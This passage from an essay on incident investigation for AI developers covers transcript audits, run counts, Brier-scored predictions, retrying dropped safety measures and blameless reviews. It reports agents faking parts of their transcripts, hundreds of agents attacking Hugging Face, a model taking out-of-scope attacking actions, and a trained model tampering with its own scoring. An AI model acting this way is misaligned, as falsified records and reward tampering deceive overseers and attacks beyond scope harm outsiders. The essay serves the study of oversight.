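To check their own data, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. If a company had made the same check on its first 285 transcripts, it would have quickly learned that many were missing.

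An audit also depends on accurate transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had faked parts of more than 7% of the transcripts they studied, replacing the command they had run with a different one. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a careful auditor would still compare some transcripts with network records that the agents could not change.

### Counts, predictions and second chances

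Publishing the number of runs takes almost no staff time, since companies already know how many they have started. AISI broke down both its runs and its unauthorised actions by model, so readers can calculate a failure rate for Mythos 5. For the Hugging Face breach, the public knows that 700 agents attacked and that OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands". The share that joined the attack could therefore be anywhere from 3.5%, if OpenAI launched 20,000, to about 0.9%, if it launched 80,000.

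Companies have some reason to be vague, because exact figures can reveal how much computing power they use or how they train their models. OpenAI had METR leave out some numbers for this reason. A regulator could collect the exact figures in confidence and publish only rates, or ask for ranges narrow enough to be useful.

Recording predictions would make it harder for investigators to adjust an explanation to fit whatever they find. Medical researchers have long had to register the main outcome of a clinical trial before it begins, for much the same reason. An AI developer could ask each investigator to write down a probability before an experiment and score it afterwards with the Brier score:

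(probability given − result)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the estimated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, before Anthropic's replays, three investigators had put the chance that clearer signs of a real target would at least halve Mythos 5's out-of-scope actions at 90%, 60% and 20%. The rate hardly changed, so they would have scored 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

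A single score could easily reflect luck, so a company would need dozens to learn whose judgement to trust. But even one written prediction is useful. If most of the team had expected the rate to fall and it didn't, nobody could later call the result obvious, and the company would know that its first explanation had failed a test its own staff thought fair.

Setting the questions in advance, as METR and OpenAI did, is a weaker version of the same idea. It prevents investigators from reporting only the questions with interesting answers. But it lets a company keep awkward questions off the list, whereas a prediction can be about anything.

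The last practice is to try rejected options again. Anthropic did this with the training exercises it had left out of Mythos 5, but only after the model had caused harm. A developer could instead schedule a second trial whenever it drops a safety measure, and decide then what result would change its mind. Denrell's model suggests that a few more trials remove most of the bias.

Trials can also test whether a company's existing safety measures work. Anthropic suspects that its work to remove faulty training tasks has prevented worse incidents. Without a trial, that belief would be hard to distinguish from superstitious learning, because nobody can observe incidents that did not happen. Anthropic therefore deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had exploited or could have exploited.

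Anthropic reports that, in simulations, the model misbehaved more severely after this training than before it, and even tampered with its own scoring. This is good evidence that faulty tasks can cause serious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about how many incidents the clean-up prevented, because in an ordinary training run sound tasks far outnumber faulty ones.

### Learning without blame

All these remedies need people to describe their own mistakes. Many software companies write blameless post-mortems, reviews that assume people acted reasonably given what they knew. Reviewers look for what made a mistake easy to make, and the company doesn't punish anyone for admitting to it.

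The management researcher Amy Edmondson has asked executives how many failures in their organisations were truly blameworthy. According to a passage quoted in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, they usually answered 2% to 5%, but said their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. If those guesses are right, more than nine in ten of the failures treated as blameworthy were not. Edmondson concludes that many failures go unreported as a result.

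Blame can also distort the decisions that monitoring depends on. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks. If managers punished them for it, the reviewers would probably start to uphold every warning, and the company would lose the benefit of their judgement. Finding out why the real warnings and the false alarms looked alike is more useful.

But a review that never assigns responsibility can protect the wrong people. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June had investigated an ambiguous alert and made a judgement. If the *New York Times* account is accurate, executives had received a specific warning about security months earlier and chosen to keep to the schedule. Describing both as failures of the system would then hide the executives' choice.

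Aviation's reporting system protects a pilot who misreads an instruction, but not one who deliberately ignores it. AI developers could similarly promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly, while recording who approved each risk and what that person had been told. OpenAI's decision to specify who can approve a restart should make these records easier to keep.

Companies should not expect the same leniency when they have harmed outsiders. American law separates investigating an air crash from deciding who should pay for it. Victims suing for damages can use the facts the NTSB gathers as evidence, but not its conclusions about the cause, which lets the board be frank. An AI accident board would need a similar rule, and the power to obtain evidence from companies that refuse to cooperate.

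### How strong the case for each remedy is

Flying has become much safer since 1976, but nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from confidential reporting, because airlines also adopted better engines, flight simulators and instruments that warn pilots about mountains and other aircraft. Crediting the reporting system with the whole improvement would itself be superstitious learning, the error that reporting is meant to remedy. Particular hazards that people fixed after reading a report are better evidence that reporting works.

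For AI, the strongest evidence is for detailed investigation with experiments. Anthropic and AISI each tested an innocent explanation of what Mythos 5 had done, and both times the model kept attacking when it would have stopped if the explanation were right. There is less evidence that the investigator has to be independent, because METR has published only one of its two investigations. The argument for independence rests more on what a company with something to hide might do, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to invite METR in.

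Statistical theory supports random audits, because a properly drawn sample gives an unbiased estimate of what the monitors miss. But no evidence yet shows that developers would act on an unwelcome result. Confidential reporting for AI engineers, a statutory accident board and recorded predictions are still proposals, even where similar practices have worked well in other fields.

A developer could test some of these proposals on itself. It might choose half of its investigations at random, require the people running them to record predictions first, and compare how often it later had to withdraw conclusions from each half. Suppose that recording predictions cut the withdrawal rate from 50% to 25%. With 20 investigations in each half, the developer would have well under a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would need nearly 60 in each half to have an 80% chance,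 so several developers would probably have to pool their results.
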